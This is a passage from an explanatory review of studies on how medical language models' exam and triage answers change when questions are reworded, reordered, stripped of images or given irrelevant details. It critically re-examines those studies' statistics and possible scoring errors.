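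*Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) describes earlier research in which people avoided "none of the above" even when they could have recalled the answer without a list of choices, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain why people avoid it.

Advice for question writers reflects the same problem. According to *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, the option is unsuitable for questions that require judgement and whose choices are not absolutely true or false. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists it among the flaws that can prevent well-prepared students from showing what they know.

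Students presumably reason about their answers, so a lower score alone can't prove that a model doesn't. Differences between the models are more informative, because all six answered the same questions with the same awkward option. The two reasoning models gave 6 and 11 fewer correct answers, while the other four gave 18 to 26 fewer. Training a model to work through intermediate steps therefore probably helps it reject a list of wrong answers, although the models also differ in other ways. The Decoder points out that Bedi and colleagues did not test stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

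### A suspected brain bleed in a patient without a brain

The medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC) is a better test because it includes physicians and does not depend on an option that people also avoid. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote its 100 multiple-choice questions so that the habitual response is wrong. They wanted to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar way of solving a problem prevents someone from seeing a better one. They kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought that a medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

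In one question, a patient who takes a blood thinner has become less alert. This combination usually raises the suspicion of bleeding in the brain, and the habitual response is to order a CT scan of the head. But the patient has anencephaly, which the question treats as the complete absence of a brain. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, set out the argument in logical form:

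brain bleed → brain present

anencephaly → no brain present

therefore: anencephaly → no brain bleed

The link between blood thinners and bleeding is only a rule of thumb, and this patient cannot have a brain bleed because the brain is missing. The correct option is to obtain more clinical information, such as whether the patient has always been this lethargic. GPT-4o's answer instead cited the patient's abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as a possible sign of a bleed, but an abnormal EEG is expected in a patient without a brain.

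The logic is sound, but some of the medical details are doubtful. People with anencephaly lack most of the brain but often have part of the brainstem, so the second line is too strong. Most also die within days of birth, so a doctor is very unlikely to see one who takes blood thinners. Kim and colleagues accept that the questions are unlikely to come up in practice. The questions were designed to expose failures rather than to measure how well a model would do with ordinary patients.

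Other questions include a test result just past a familiar cut-off, along with a reason why the cut-off doesn't apply to the patient. In 53 of the 100 questions, one answer option is to seek more information. On a question about an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring again on the forehead with a specialised cuff that doesn't exist.

Kim and colleagues ran each model 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs to vary the wording. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the models, averaging 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% and o1 with 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, significantly more than any of the models. They had two hours for the whole test, or 72 seconds per question, so they might have done better with more time.

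### Newer reasoning models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues published their results in November 2025 but tested models from around the end of 2024. In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues, many of them from the same team, reported results for newer models on the same 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%, 23 points above the best model in the earlier paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning also performed about as well as the physicians, with no significant difference. GPT-5.1 based treatment on the patient's condition and did not suggest measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

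The poor results published in 2025 therefore don't describe reasoning models in general. Those models faced the same multiple-choice format and misleading cues, so it is possible for a language model to overcome both.

Claude's nine-point lead over the physicians is weaker evidence. Only five physicians were tested, so the confidence interval for their average is 55% to 75%, and the difference from Claude was not significant. Claude's narrower interval, 74% to 76%, seems to reflect repeated runs on the same questions. Its score could easily differ by eight points on a new set of 100 questions of similar difficulty.

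Shidara and colleagues also examined the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed. Claude was reliably right on 11 of them and reliably wrong on five. The researchers suggest that strong models may be less susceptible to the Einstellung effect than people are, but selecting questions that people got wrong guarantees a low human score. If they had selected the 20 questions that Claude missed most often, the physicians would probably have scored higher than Claude.

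More flexible reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. The questions are public, so the newer models may have seen them in training. And because the habitual response is always wrong, a model could do well by avoiding the obvious answer, or by asking for more information whenever that is an option. Paired questions would help rule this out. One version would describe the patient without a brain, and the other would describe someone with the same symptoms and an intact brain, who does need the scan. A model that had only learned to avoid the obvious answer would miss the second patient's bleed.

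*MedEinst* (2026), another test of the Einstellung effect, suggests that strong reasoning models still have the problem. It analyzes diagnostic errors by DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B. In some cases a model never mentioned the decisive evidence. In others it mentioned the evidence but settled on the most likely diagnosis without checking whether the evidence ruled it out. More advanced models such as GPT-5 sometimes invented a mechanism to make the contradicting evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who read only the explanation might find it convincing, because it would appear to account for the finding that should have changed the answer.

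## Exam questions with reordered or relabelled options

Reordering the options, or renaming A to D as I to IV, should not make a question harder the way replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers" does. Reordering and renaming keep the right answer on the list, so a model that chooses by medical content should choose it again. Yet some researchers report that accuracy halves when the options are shuffled, while others find a change of about one percentage point. At least one of the large falls looks like a scoring error.

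Patients don't send chatbots lettered answer options, so these tests provide little direct evidence about medical advice. They can show whether a high exam score comes from medical knowledge or from familiarity with the exam.

### How order could affect an answer

A model may choose a particular letter more often than that letter is correct. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, 4,183 questions from MedMCQA. The model answered A 45.9% of the time, but A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions. When the prompt began with three worked examples, it answered A 76.0% of the time.

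Shuffling the options has a limited effect on the score of a model that prefers one letter, because it moves right answers into the preferred position as well as out of it. A model that always answers A would score 32.2% on these questions in their original order and 25% after a random shuffle, when each letter is right equally often. This drop of about 7 points is the largest that a letter preference could cause on this exam. If each letter were right equally often in the original order, a preference would not lower the score on average, even if shuffling changed many individual answers.

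Memorisation could lower accuracy far more. MedQA and MedMCQA are public, and a model trained on a question may have memorised that the answer was C. If it still answers C after the options are shuffled, its accuracy on memorised questions could fall from 100% to 25%. If it has memorised the text of the answer instead, the order makes no difference.

Like any other edit, reordering the options can also change a model's answer when it gives two of them nearly equal probability. A shuffle can therefore change many answers while accuracy stays about the same.

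### Diagnosing from a missing image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) shuffled the options of 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They chose questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying medical image. The text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" The models answered with and without the image, choosing from five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

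| Model | No image, original order (%) | No image, shuffled (%) | Image, original order (%) | Image, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 66.3 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 33.1 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| o3 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| o4-mini | 33.7 | 33.7 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 0.6 | 46.3 | 46.9 |

After the options were shuffled, GPT-5's accuracy fell when the image was missing but rose when it was included. The fall was therefore on questions the model lacked the evidence to answer, and a doctor without the image could only guess too. GPT-4o usually declined to answer without the image. That is sensible, but it was scored as wrong, and the prompt told the models to reply only with an option.

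The fall is also small. GPT-5 went from 66 right answers to 56, and the paper does not report how many individual answers changed. If 20 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Gu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's gain of eight questions with the image may be random, but they treat its loss of ten without the image as evidence of shortcuts. Three models did fall together, which makes chance a less likely explanation. (The paper describes a fall in all the models, but o4-mini's score did not change.)

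GPT-5 also kept most of its advantage over guessing when the options were shuffled. Without the image, it beat chance by 17.7 points in the original order and by 12.0 points in the shuffled order.

In one example, the right answer is option B, dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. Without the image, GPT-5, Gemini and o4-mini all chose it, and they chose it again after the shuffle moved it to E, so they were following the diagnosis rather than the letter. The paper states at one point that only the wrong options changed places, but the right answer moved in all three of its published examples.

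Replacing some of the options shows more clearly how the models were guessing. Gu and colleagues replaced one to four of the wrong options with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is chance. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the image makes unrelated diagnoses easy to rule out.

GPT-5 seems to have relied on a cue in the original set of options. If it had simply favoured diagnoses that are often right, it would still have favoured dermatomyositis somewhat when the other options were unrelated. It may have taken a shortcut, either by recognising the whole list from a public quiz or by exploiting the way people write exams. Wrong options usually resemble the right one, so the diagnosis that has most in common with the others is a good guess.

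Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's accuracy to 42.9%. Gu and colleagues interpret this gain as a sign of greater confidence in the right answer. A simpler explanation is that the model ignored "Unknown" and chose from four options instead of five. If its errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong options, removing one of them would have raised its accuracy to about 45%. They describe the gain as consistent across models, but o3's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

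When the image is present, models do more than repeat a remembered answer. In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, down from 83.3% with the original images. A model that only remembered the original answers would have scored zero, though the researchers present the drop as a collapse.

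### Falls of 45 points and falls of one

Four studies shuffled the options of questions that a model could answer from the text alone. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with GPT-4o mini as a side check while auditing whether models' written reasoning determines their answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan made shuffling one of their main experiments on MedGemma-4B. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, tested two models on six medical exams, with three runs of each. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tested two versions of Qwen3-14B that they had trained on medical questions. The table shows the better one.

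| Study | Model | Questions | What moved | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | MedQA (200) | All options | 76.5 | 32.0 |
| | | MedMCQA (200) | All options | 69.5 | 42.5 |
| | | MMLU, medical (200) | All options | 86.0 | 41.0 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B | MedMCQA (4,183) | All options | 47.6 | 27.3 |
| Yang, Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Six exams | All options | 66.7 | 67.0 |
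| | Qwen2.5-7B | Six exams | All options | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| Kansal and Jha | Trained Qwen3-14B | ICD-Bench (3,675) | Wrong options only | 83.6 | 82.5 |

The choice of exam does not explain the conflict, because GPT-4o mini lost 44.5 points on MedQA while DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-7B each changed by less than one point on it. Model strength does not explain it either. Weaker models usually react more to edits, but Qwen2.5-7B was stable despite scoring only about 60% on MedQA.

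The falls were larger in Xu and colleagues' audit than in Sadanandan and Behzadan's study, and the difference in prompts does not explain why. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked for a single letter, while the audit's standard prompt asks the model to reason step by step first. That should make it easier to follow the content of the options, and so lead to smaller falls, because the model has usually named its answer before it gives the letter.

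Kansal and Jha describe shuffling only the wrong options, which is a milder test because the right answer kept its letter. Their trained models' scores fell by about one point, while Gu and colleagues found falls of 4 to 6 points in GPT-5 and Gemini. Kansal and Jha credit their training data for the smaller fall. But GPT-5 and Gemini were answering image questions without the image, while the trained models had all the information they needed. Kansal and Jha also report no shuffled score for the original Qwen3-14B, so the training may have made no difference.

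The stable results are also limited because Yang, Deng and their colleagues measured only accuracy. Their models may have changed many answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right, which would leave accuracy nearly the same.

Letter preference cannot explain the large falls, since it could lower accuracy by at most 7 points on MedMCQA. Memorisation could explain them in principle, but to lose 44.5 points on MedQA, GPT-4o mini would have to repeat a memorised letter on roughly six questions in ten, even after reasoning about the options in their new order. In the rest of the audit, it changed only about 1% of its answers after edits that left the clinical content intact. This stability is equally consistent with memorised letters and with medical knowledge.

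### Marking with the old answer key

The researchers may also have graded the shuffled questions with the original answer key. If a shuffle moves the right answer from B to D, a model that chooses by content answers D, but this counts as wrong because the old key lists B.

The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original questions, and suppose that order has no effect on which option it picks. If every option moves one place along, a right answer never matches the old key, and a wrong answer matches it about a third of the time:

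score = (1 − a) / 3

In a random shuffle, the right option keeps its letter a quarter of the time:

score = ¼a + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = ¼

Every model would then score 25%, however good it is. If only the wrong options move, the score stays at a.

Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options in four ways, and their results are close to what this error would produce:

| What moved | Expected with the old key (%) | Reported accuracy (%) |
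|---|---|---|
| Wrong options only | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| All options, at random | 25.0 | 27.3 |
| All options, by one place | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| All options, by two places | 17.5 | 21.9 |

A model that always repeated its original letter would produce the same expected scores, so this pattern alone can't distinguish a scoring error from extreme dependence on letters. In another experiment, which can distinguish them, the researchers ran 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders and converted every answer back to the original options before scoring. Accuracy averaged 45.1% and differed by only a point or two between orders. A model that repeated its letters would have scored about 25% in the new orders.

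Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The text gives a loss of 8.9 points when only the wrong options moved, but the table shows no loss. The paper also reports that, for 16.9% of the questions, the model gave a different answer in each of five orders, which is impossible with four options.

The paper's headline figure, that MedGemma-4B changed 59.1% of its answers after reordering, is therefore unreliable. It averages the rates for four reorderings, which range from 36.1% when only the wrong options moved to 72.9% when every option moved one place. If the researchers compared letters without converting them back, a model that kept choosing the same option would appear to change its answer whenever that option moved. The true rate may still be high. In the experiment that did convert the answers, agreement across the four orders averaged only 70.0%. The model gets fewer than half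 the questions right, so it is presumably unsure about many of them. Taking the majority answer over the four orders raised its accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%.

The explanation fits Xu and colleagues' results less well. If the researchers had used the old key, GPT-4o mini should have scored about 25% on all three exams, but it scored 32.0%, 42.5% and 41.0%. To produce those scores, the error would have to affect only some of the questions, or the shuffles would have to leave the right option in place more often than chance. The model's written reasoning could show whether it named the right option and then gave the wrong letter, but the researchers stored only the letters for the commercial models. Until someone repeats the test, a fall of 45 points in one model on 200 questions is weak evidence against the stable results.

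### Seven versions of each question

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) combined reordering and relabelling with other changes. They gave eleven models seven versions of each of 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. In one question, the models had to pick the step most directly necessary for a beating heart muscle cell to relax. The right answer is "Efflux of calcium ions", and the wrong options are an influx of sodium and two kinds of calcium influx.

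| Version | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Standard | Choose from the original options, A to D |
| Fixed position | Choose from the same options, with the right one always at D |
| No labels | Choose from options without letters |
| Roman numerals | Choose from options I to IV |
| Select incorrect | Pick out the three wrong options |
| None provided | Recognise that "None of the provided options" has replaced the right one |
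| Open question | Answer without any options |

The researchers calculated each model's accuracy on each version and how often it answered all seven versions of a question correctly. The fourth column shows how often a model would get all seven right if its errors fell on random questions, independently for each version. This is the average accuracy raised to the seventh power, which for GPT-5-mini is 0.844⁷, or about 31%.

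| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest version (%) | All seven right if errors were independent (%) | All seven right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 64.1 | 31 | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 63.5 | 24 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 55.2 | 25 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 58.0 | 29.4 | 2 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1 | 5.9 | 1 | 3.3 |

GPT-5-mini answered all seven versions correctly for 58.0% of the questions, almost twice the share expected if its errors were independent. Its errors therefore cluster on certain questions instead of being spread evenly across all of them.

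Much of the gap between 84.4% and 58.0%, which Cocchieri and colleagues use to argue that high accuracy hides low reliability, comes from a single version. Every model did worst when the right option was swapped out, as in the study by Bedi and colleagues, and a model's score on its worst version limits how often it can get all seven right. GPT-5-mini failed that version for 35.9% of the questions. For only another 6.1%, it got that version right but failed at least one of the other six. When it recognised that the right option was missing, it got all six other versions right about 90% of the time.

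The paper calls all seven versions semantically equivalent, but rejecting every option, or answering without options, is a different task from choosing the best one. Reordering and relabelling the options come closer to equivalence, and they lowered scores much less. GPT-5-mini scored between 80.8% and 90.6% on every version except the one with the missing answer, so moving the right answer to D, or removing or changing the labels, lowered its score by at most 10 points. The same changes lowered Gemini's score by at most 7 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by at most 5. When a model changed its answer in only one of the seven versions, it was usually the version with the missing answer, the one asking for the wrong options or the open question.

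MedGemma-4B's scores here are also evidence against the large drops that Sadanandan and Behzadan report for the same model. It scored at least 60% on five of the seven versions. The two low scores, 40.7% and 5.9%, appear to come from the version that asked for the wrong options and the one with the missing answer, which were the hardest for small models. If so, it scored at least 60% even when the right answer was always at D.

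The researchers ran each version only once, and the reasoning models ran at their default temperature, so random variation between runs lowers the share of questions answered correctly in all seven versions. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly would get seven identical copies of it all right only 70% of the time. Running the standard version seven times would have shown how much of GPT-5-mini's shortfall comes from rewording. The researchers also set GPT-5-mini and Gemini to a low reasoning effort to save money, and they acknowledge that this may understate what the models can do.

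Questions from MedMCQA were the least stable. GPT-5-mini answered all seven versions correctly for 39.1% of them, compared with 65.9% for MedQA. MedMCQA questions average 14 words and MedQA questions 118, so a model may depend more on the options to understand what a MedMCQA question is asking.

Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma-4B and MediPhi-3.8B got all seven versions of a question right less often than the general models they came from, but Llama3-Med42-8B did so more often than Llama-3-8B (12.9% against 8.9%). The paper's conclusion that specialisation offers no gain in robustness does not account for that exception.

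### Answering without the question

Cocchieri and colleagues also gave three models the options without the question. Excluding the version with the missing answer, the models scored 33% to 44% on MedQA and MedMCQA and 42% to 52% on the medical parts of MMLU. Random guessing would score 25%.

The heart muscle question shows how this is possible. Three of its options describe an influx and one an efflux, so a test-taker might pick the odd one out. In other questions, the right answer may be longer or more precise than the rest. A model could also work out from four related drugs what the question was probably about, or recognise the options from its training data. The test does not separate these explanations, but newly written questions would rule out recognition from training data. Gu and colleagues' image questions are almost the same test when the image is removed, because "What is the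 diagnosis?" adds little to a list of diseases.

Without the question, the models gave the same answer across all the versions for only 14% to 20% of the items, which suggests that their guesses are unstable. Cocchieri and colleagues take it as proof of instability that the models were right on every version for fewer than 10% of items, but this is weaker evidence. That figure was almost guaranteed to be low, because the versions again include the one with the missing answer, and a model that can't see the question has no reason to reject all the options. GPT-5-mini got only 3.5% of that version right on MedQA.

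Good guessing inflates a high exam score less than these results might suggest. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)g

For a model that scores 90%, k is 87% if it guesses at random and 83% if it guesses as well as the models that saw only the options, which scored about 42%. The same change lowers k much more for a model that scores 50%, from 33% to 14%. A weak model is probably also worse at guessing from the options, so its true k should lie between those two values.

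## What the cases share and what explains the changed answers

The table compares seven of the main experiments. Its fifth column shows whether the researchers subtracted run-to-run variation.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Newest model | Size of the effect | Repeats subtracted | Doctors compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025 | Spelling, layout, tone and gender in patient messages | Llama 3 (2024) | 7.3 points more changes in advice on managing at home | Yes, for the original only | On the originals only |
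| *Sense and Sensitivity* | Gender and tone | MedGemma-27B (2025) | Accuracy 2 to 15 points lower after gender edits | No, majority of three runs | Yes |
| Omar and colleagues | Labels for race, housing, income and sexuality | Early 2025 at the latest | Mental health assessments 6 to 7 times as frequent for some groups | No | As a reference |
| Yun and colleagues | Positive or negative wording | GPT-5.1 (2025) | 4.2 points less agreement | Yes, for the positive wording only | No |
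| Vishwanath and colleagues | One irrelevant sentence | o3 (2025) | Accuracy 1.3 to 17.9 points lower | No | No |
| Bedi and colleagues | Right option replaced | o3-mini (2025) | Accuracy 9 to 38 points lower | No | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Order of the options | GPT-5 (2025) | Up to 6 points lower without the image, little change with it | No | No |

Ranking the rows by size would be misleading because changed advice, lost accuracy and lost agreement are different quantities. The controls are also limited. Only two teams subtracted run-to-run variation, and each measured it for just one of its two versions. Only *Sense and Sensitivity* had doctors judge the edited cases.

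### Tone, model size and reasoning

In the typo experiment, colourful language changed more advice than typos did. The gap was clearest on tests and referrals, where Gourabathina and colleagues found 6.88 extra changes per 100 answers for colourful language and 0.88 for typos. But hedged language, the other tone edit, changed advice on visits less than typos did. The larger effect was therefore specific to colourful language, which also added the most words.

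In *Sense and Sensitivity*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 10.9 points after tone edits and 3.4 after gender edits, but the larger drop may partly reflect which cases had their tone edited. The researchers edited tone only in Reddit posts and cancer cases, about a third of the cases the physicians judged, and compared the results with the baseline for all cases. If Reddit posts are harder to judge than exam vignettes, accuracy on them would be lower even without an edit. The physicians' accuracy was also lower in the tone conditions. According to the paper's appendix, these differences should not be read as the effect of the edit alone.

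Stronger models usually lost less accuracy, as they did with irrelevant sentences, but medical training brought no consistent benefit. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked twelve models 2,576 exam questions with and without answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. The two medical models, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest that medical models rely more on the options.

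The gap between medical and general models mostly disappears if we measure the loss as a share of each model's original accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost 52% and MedGemma-4B 51%, while MedGemma-27B and the general model Qwen3.5-9B each lost 44%. The study didn't include the general models that Google built MedGemma from, so we can't isolate the effect of medical training. GPT-5.6 Luna was the most accurate model without answer options and lost the least by either measure (23.9 points, or 27%).

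Reasoning models did better on altered exam questions. They lost the fewest correct answers when "None of the other answers" replaced the right option, and Qwen3-8B lost less accuracy from irrelevant sentences with its reasoning mode on. The evidence from patient cases is less favourable, because DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more accuracy after gender edits than any other model in *Sense and Sensitivity*. The test settings may have lowered its accuracy. The software always chose the most probable next token, which can make reasoning models repeat themselves, and a limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off some answers. But both problems would also affect the unedited cases, so they don't fully explain the loss after the edits.

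### Models released in 2026

None of the seven experiments includes a model released in 2026, but several other studies do. Manoranjan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis. Five of the twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested date from 2026, the newest from July. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) included DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 in an experiment on choosing between two patients.

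ChatGPT Health is a less clear example. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it two days after its launch in January 2026, but according to their log, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini, which dates from 2025.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives error rates for newer models on respiratory questions. In 50 responses to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency 4 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 8 times, and Grok 4.1 did so 11 times. These figures measure how often the models were wrong, not whether rewording a question would change the answer.

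None of these studies tests typos or a dramatic tone. Two experiments in the table do, and the newest model in them is from May 2025.

### Run-to-run variation

Chance explains most of the raw disagreement in the framing experiment, but not why irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy in every model that Vishwanath and colleagues tested. If chance alone changed the answers, average accuracy would stay the same, and edited versions would disagree with the originals no more often than repeated runs of the same question disagree with each other.

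Chance is an even weaker explanation in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Four of the five models ran at a temperature of 0.1, where answers vary little, and the researchers took the majority answer from three runs. Qwen2.5-32B still lost 10.4 points after gender edits. Random variation affects counts of changed answers more than it affects average scores over many cases.

### Cases near a decision threshold

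A small push can change a decision that was already close. To see how much, we can express a probability p as log-odds:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

On this scale a 50% chance is 0, and higher chances are positive numbers. Suppose that an edit adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a model advises a visit (the figures are invented):

| Chance before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
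| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.89 | 87% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.44 | 97% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.10 | 99.4% |

The same push raises the probability by 12 percentage points in the undecided case and by 2 in the case at 95%. If the model always gives its more probable answer, the edit changes that answer only in cases that started between 38% and 50%. So if this explanation is right, changed answers should be concentrated in borderline cases.

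Hong and colleagues found this pattern with irrelevant sentences, which switched far more answers when the model's first choice had only a narrow lead. Ramaswamy and colleagues found something similar in ChatGPT Health. Half of their 60 vignettes were borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. When the researchers added a statement in which family or friends played down the symptoms, shifted recommendations in borderline cases rose from 8 of 240 responses to 32 of 240. The statement had no significant effect in clear cases.

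The two results are not directly comparable, however. According to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the researchers counted any shift in the borderline cases, but only recommendations with too little urgency in the clear ones. In the clear cases, 20 of 112 recommendations had too little urgency without the reassurance, and 15 of 112 did with it.

The borderline cases suggest that the shifts were concentrated in a few cases. Pooling all the responses gives an odds ratio of about 4.5, but the researchers' model, which lets the tendency to shift vary by case, gives 11.7. A difference this large arises when some cases are much more prone to shifting than others.

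The direction of the shifts is less certain. The paper's abstract reports that most were towards less urgent care, but the count is 21 of 40, and 8 of those 40 shifts happened without reassurance. Between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts with reassurance were therefore towards less urgent care. Almost all of the 32 stayed within the range that physicians accepted, so they probably did little harm.

A case that is clear to a doctor can still be borderline for a model. One of the clear emergencies was a man whose asthma attack was getting worse despite four uses of his inhaler. When his test results were included, ChatGPT Health told him to go to the emergency department in 3 of 16 versions of the case and to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 13. Small changes in wording could have serious consequences for a patient like him.

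The threshold explanation also does not account for the larger effects. Irrelevant sentences still changed some answers that the models had favored by a wide margin. GPT-4o lost over 40% of its correct answers when "None of the other answers" replaced the right option, and it was unlikely to be nearly undecided on that many questions. Even where the explanation fits, it predicts which answers will change but does not explain why the edit shifted them.

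### Choosing between two patients

Gibson and colleagues varied how close a decision was. They asked four models which of two patients should have priority for treatment, and each answer was given as a probability for Person A and Person B. Successful treatment would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Person A had an 85% chance of success (17.0 QALYs on average). Person B had an 82.5% chance (16.5 QALYs) in one version and a 78.75% chance (15.75 QALYs) in another.

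The researchers then asked again with one added sentence about the patients' backgrounds, for example that B was the primary caregiver in a family or had a lower income. Although the prompt told the models to focus on clinical factors, caregiving, low income and parenthood moved probability towards B in all four models. Sex had no meaningful effect in any model. When the researchers swapped the labels, the probability tended to move towards A, so the patients' position on the page doesn't explain the result.

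The shifts were larger when the gap between the patients was 0.5 QALYs than when it was 1.25, and they disappeared at a gap of 5, as the threshold explanation predicts. When the label was more emotive, such as "disadvantaged background" instead of "lower-income background", GPT-5-mini switched to B in nearly every run.

The researchers also tested whether the size of the shift depends on a model's earlier answer being visible. For the smallest gap and the less serious decision, they asked the second question both in the same conversation and in a new one. The size of the shift differed significantly between the two in 16 of 32 combinations of model and label, where one or two would be expected by chance. In 11 of the 16, the model moved further towards B when its first answer was visible. In the other five it moved less, and four of those came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which seems to have stuck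 to its first answer.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the same question again with one new sentence infers that the sentence is supposed to matter. Repeating the scenario word for word had no significant effect, so being asked twice isn't enough to change the answer. Adding a meaningless detail about the case number also had no significant effect.

Most of the experiments in the table start a new conversation for each version. A detail that a patient mentions halfway through a chat could affect the advice more or less than those experiments suggest.

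### Edits that changed the clinical meaning

If the edits changed the models' answers by accidentally altering the medical facts, doctors' advice should change too. The models' losses should also disappear in cases where the doctors' verdict stayed the same, and purely mechanical edits should have no effect.

The medical students' changed advice on exam summaries fits this explanation, because Gourabathina and colleagues suspect that the summaries hid clinical details. Some gender edits may also have changed the meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* used a list of words to remove cases where sex matters. The list excludes any case that mentions the thyroid or an ultrasound but, like the filter in the typo experiment, does not exclude heart complaints.

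But changes in meaning can't fully explain the different answers. In the cases where the physicians' verdict stayed the same, GPT-4o still lost 6.0 points on visits, 2.6 on tests and referrals and 2.2 on managing at home, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.3 points on visits. A few hidden differences in meaning are unlikely to produce losses that large. Extra spaces and capital letters, which add no medical information, also changed advice in the typo experiment.

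### Shortcuts and memorised questions

A model that relies on a cue as a shortcut should do worse when the cue is removed, even if the medical problem is the same. It should also follow the cue when the cue is misleading.

Two results from exam questions are good evidence of this. GPT-5 guessed answers without the image, and irrelevant sentences drew models towards a particular wrong option. The evidence that models memorised particular questions is weaker, because when the right option was missing, their accuracy fell almost as much on private exam questions as on public ones.

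If a model relies on a shortcut when reading patient messages, its advice should shift in a consistent direction. For instance, a model that had learned that dramatic patients usually have minor complaints should recommend less care when a message uses colourful language. In the typo experiment, the edits moved advice on managing at home about equally in both directions. A mixture of shortcuts for different complaints could produce the same result, but nobody has identified them.

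Nananukul and Kejriwal tested memorisation more directly. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they came from. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest success rate, at 26.8% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at 9.3%.

On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the answer options, the figures were 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that the gap doubled, but this doesn't show that memory matters more without the options. High scores have less room to rise, and in log-odds the two gaps are almost the same (0.58 and 0.59).

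Easy questions could produce the gap without any memorisation. Suppose the options are four vitamins. If the question is the obvious one, which deficiency causes scurvy, a model that knows the textbook fact can both guess the question and answer it. If the question is about a rare interaction between one of the vitamins and a drug, the model is less likely to do either.

The researchers' checks support this explanation. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions. Both rated 107 of them as something a model could infer from the options and standard textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that must have come from memory. This check is limited because the models had been prompted not to invent patient details. In a second check, the models had to complete 180 questions after receiving the first half of each. Naming the source exam barely changed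 how closely the completions matched the originals.

Even if memorization caused the whole gap, it would add less than 2 points to any model's overall accuracy. Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, was 6.0 points more accurate on the 26.8% of questions it could reconstruct, which would add 0.268 × 6.0 = 1.6 points. The true contribution could be larger, since a model might have memorized an answer without being able to reconstruct the question from its options.

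### Unfamiliar answer formats

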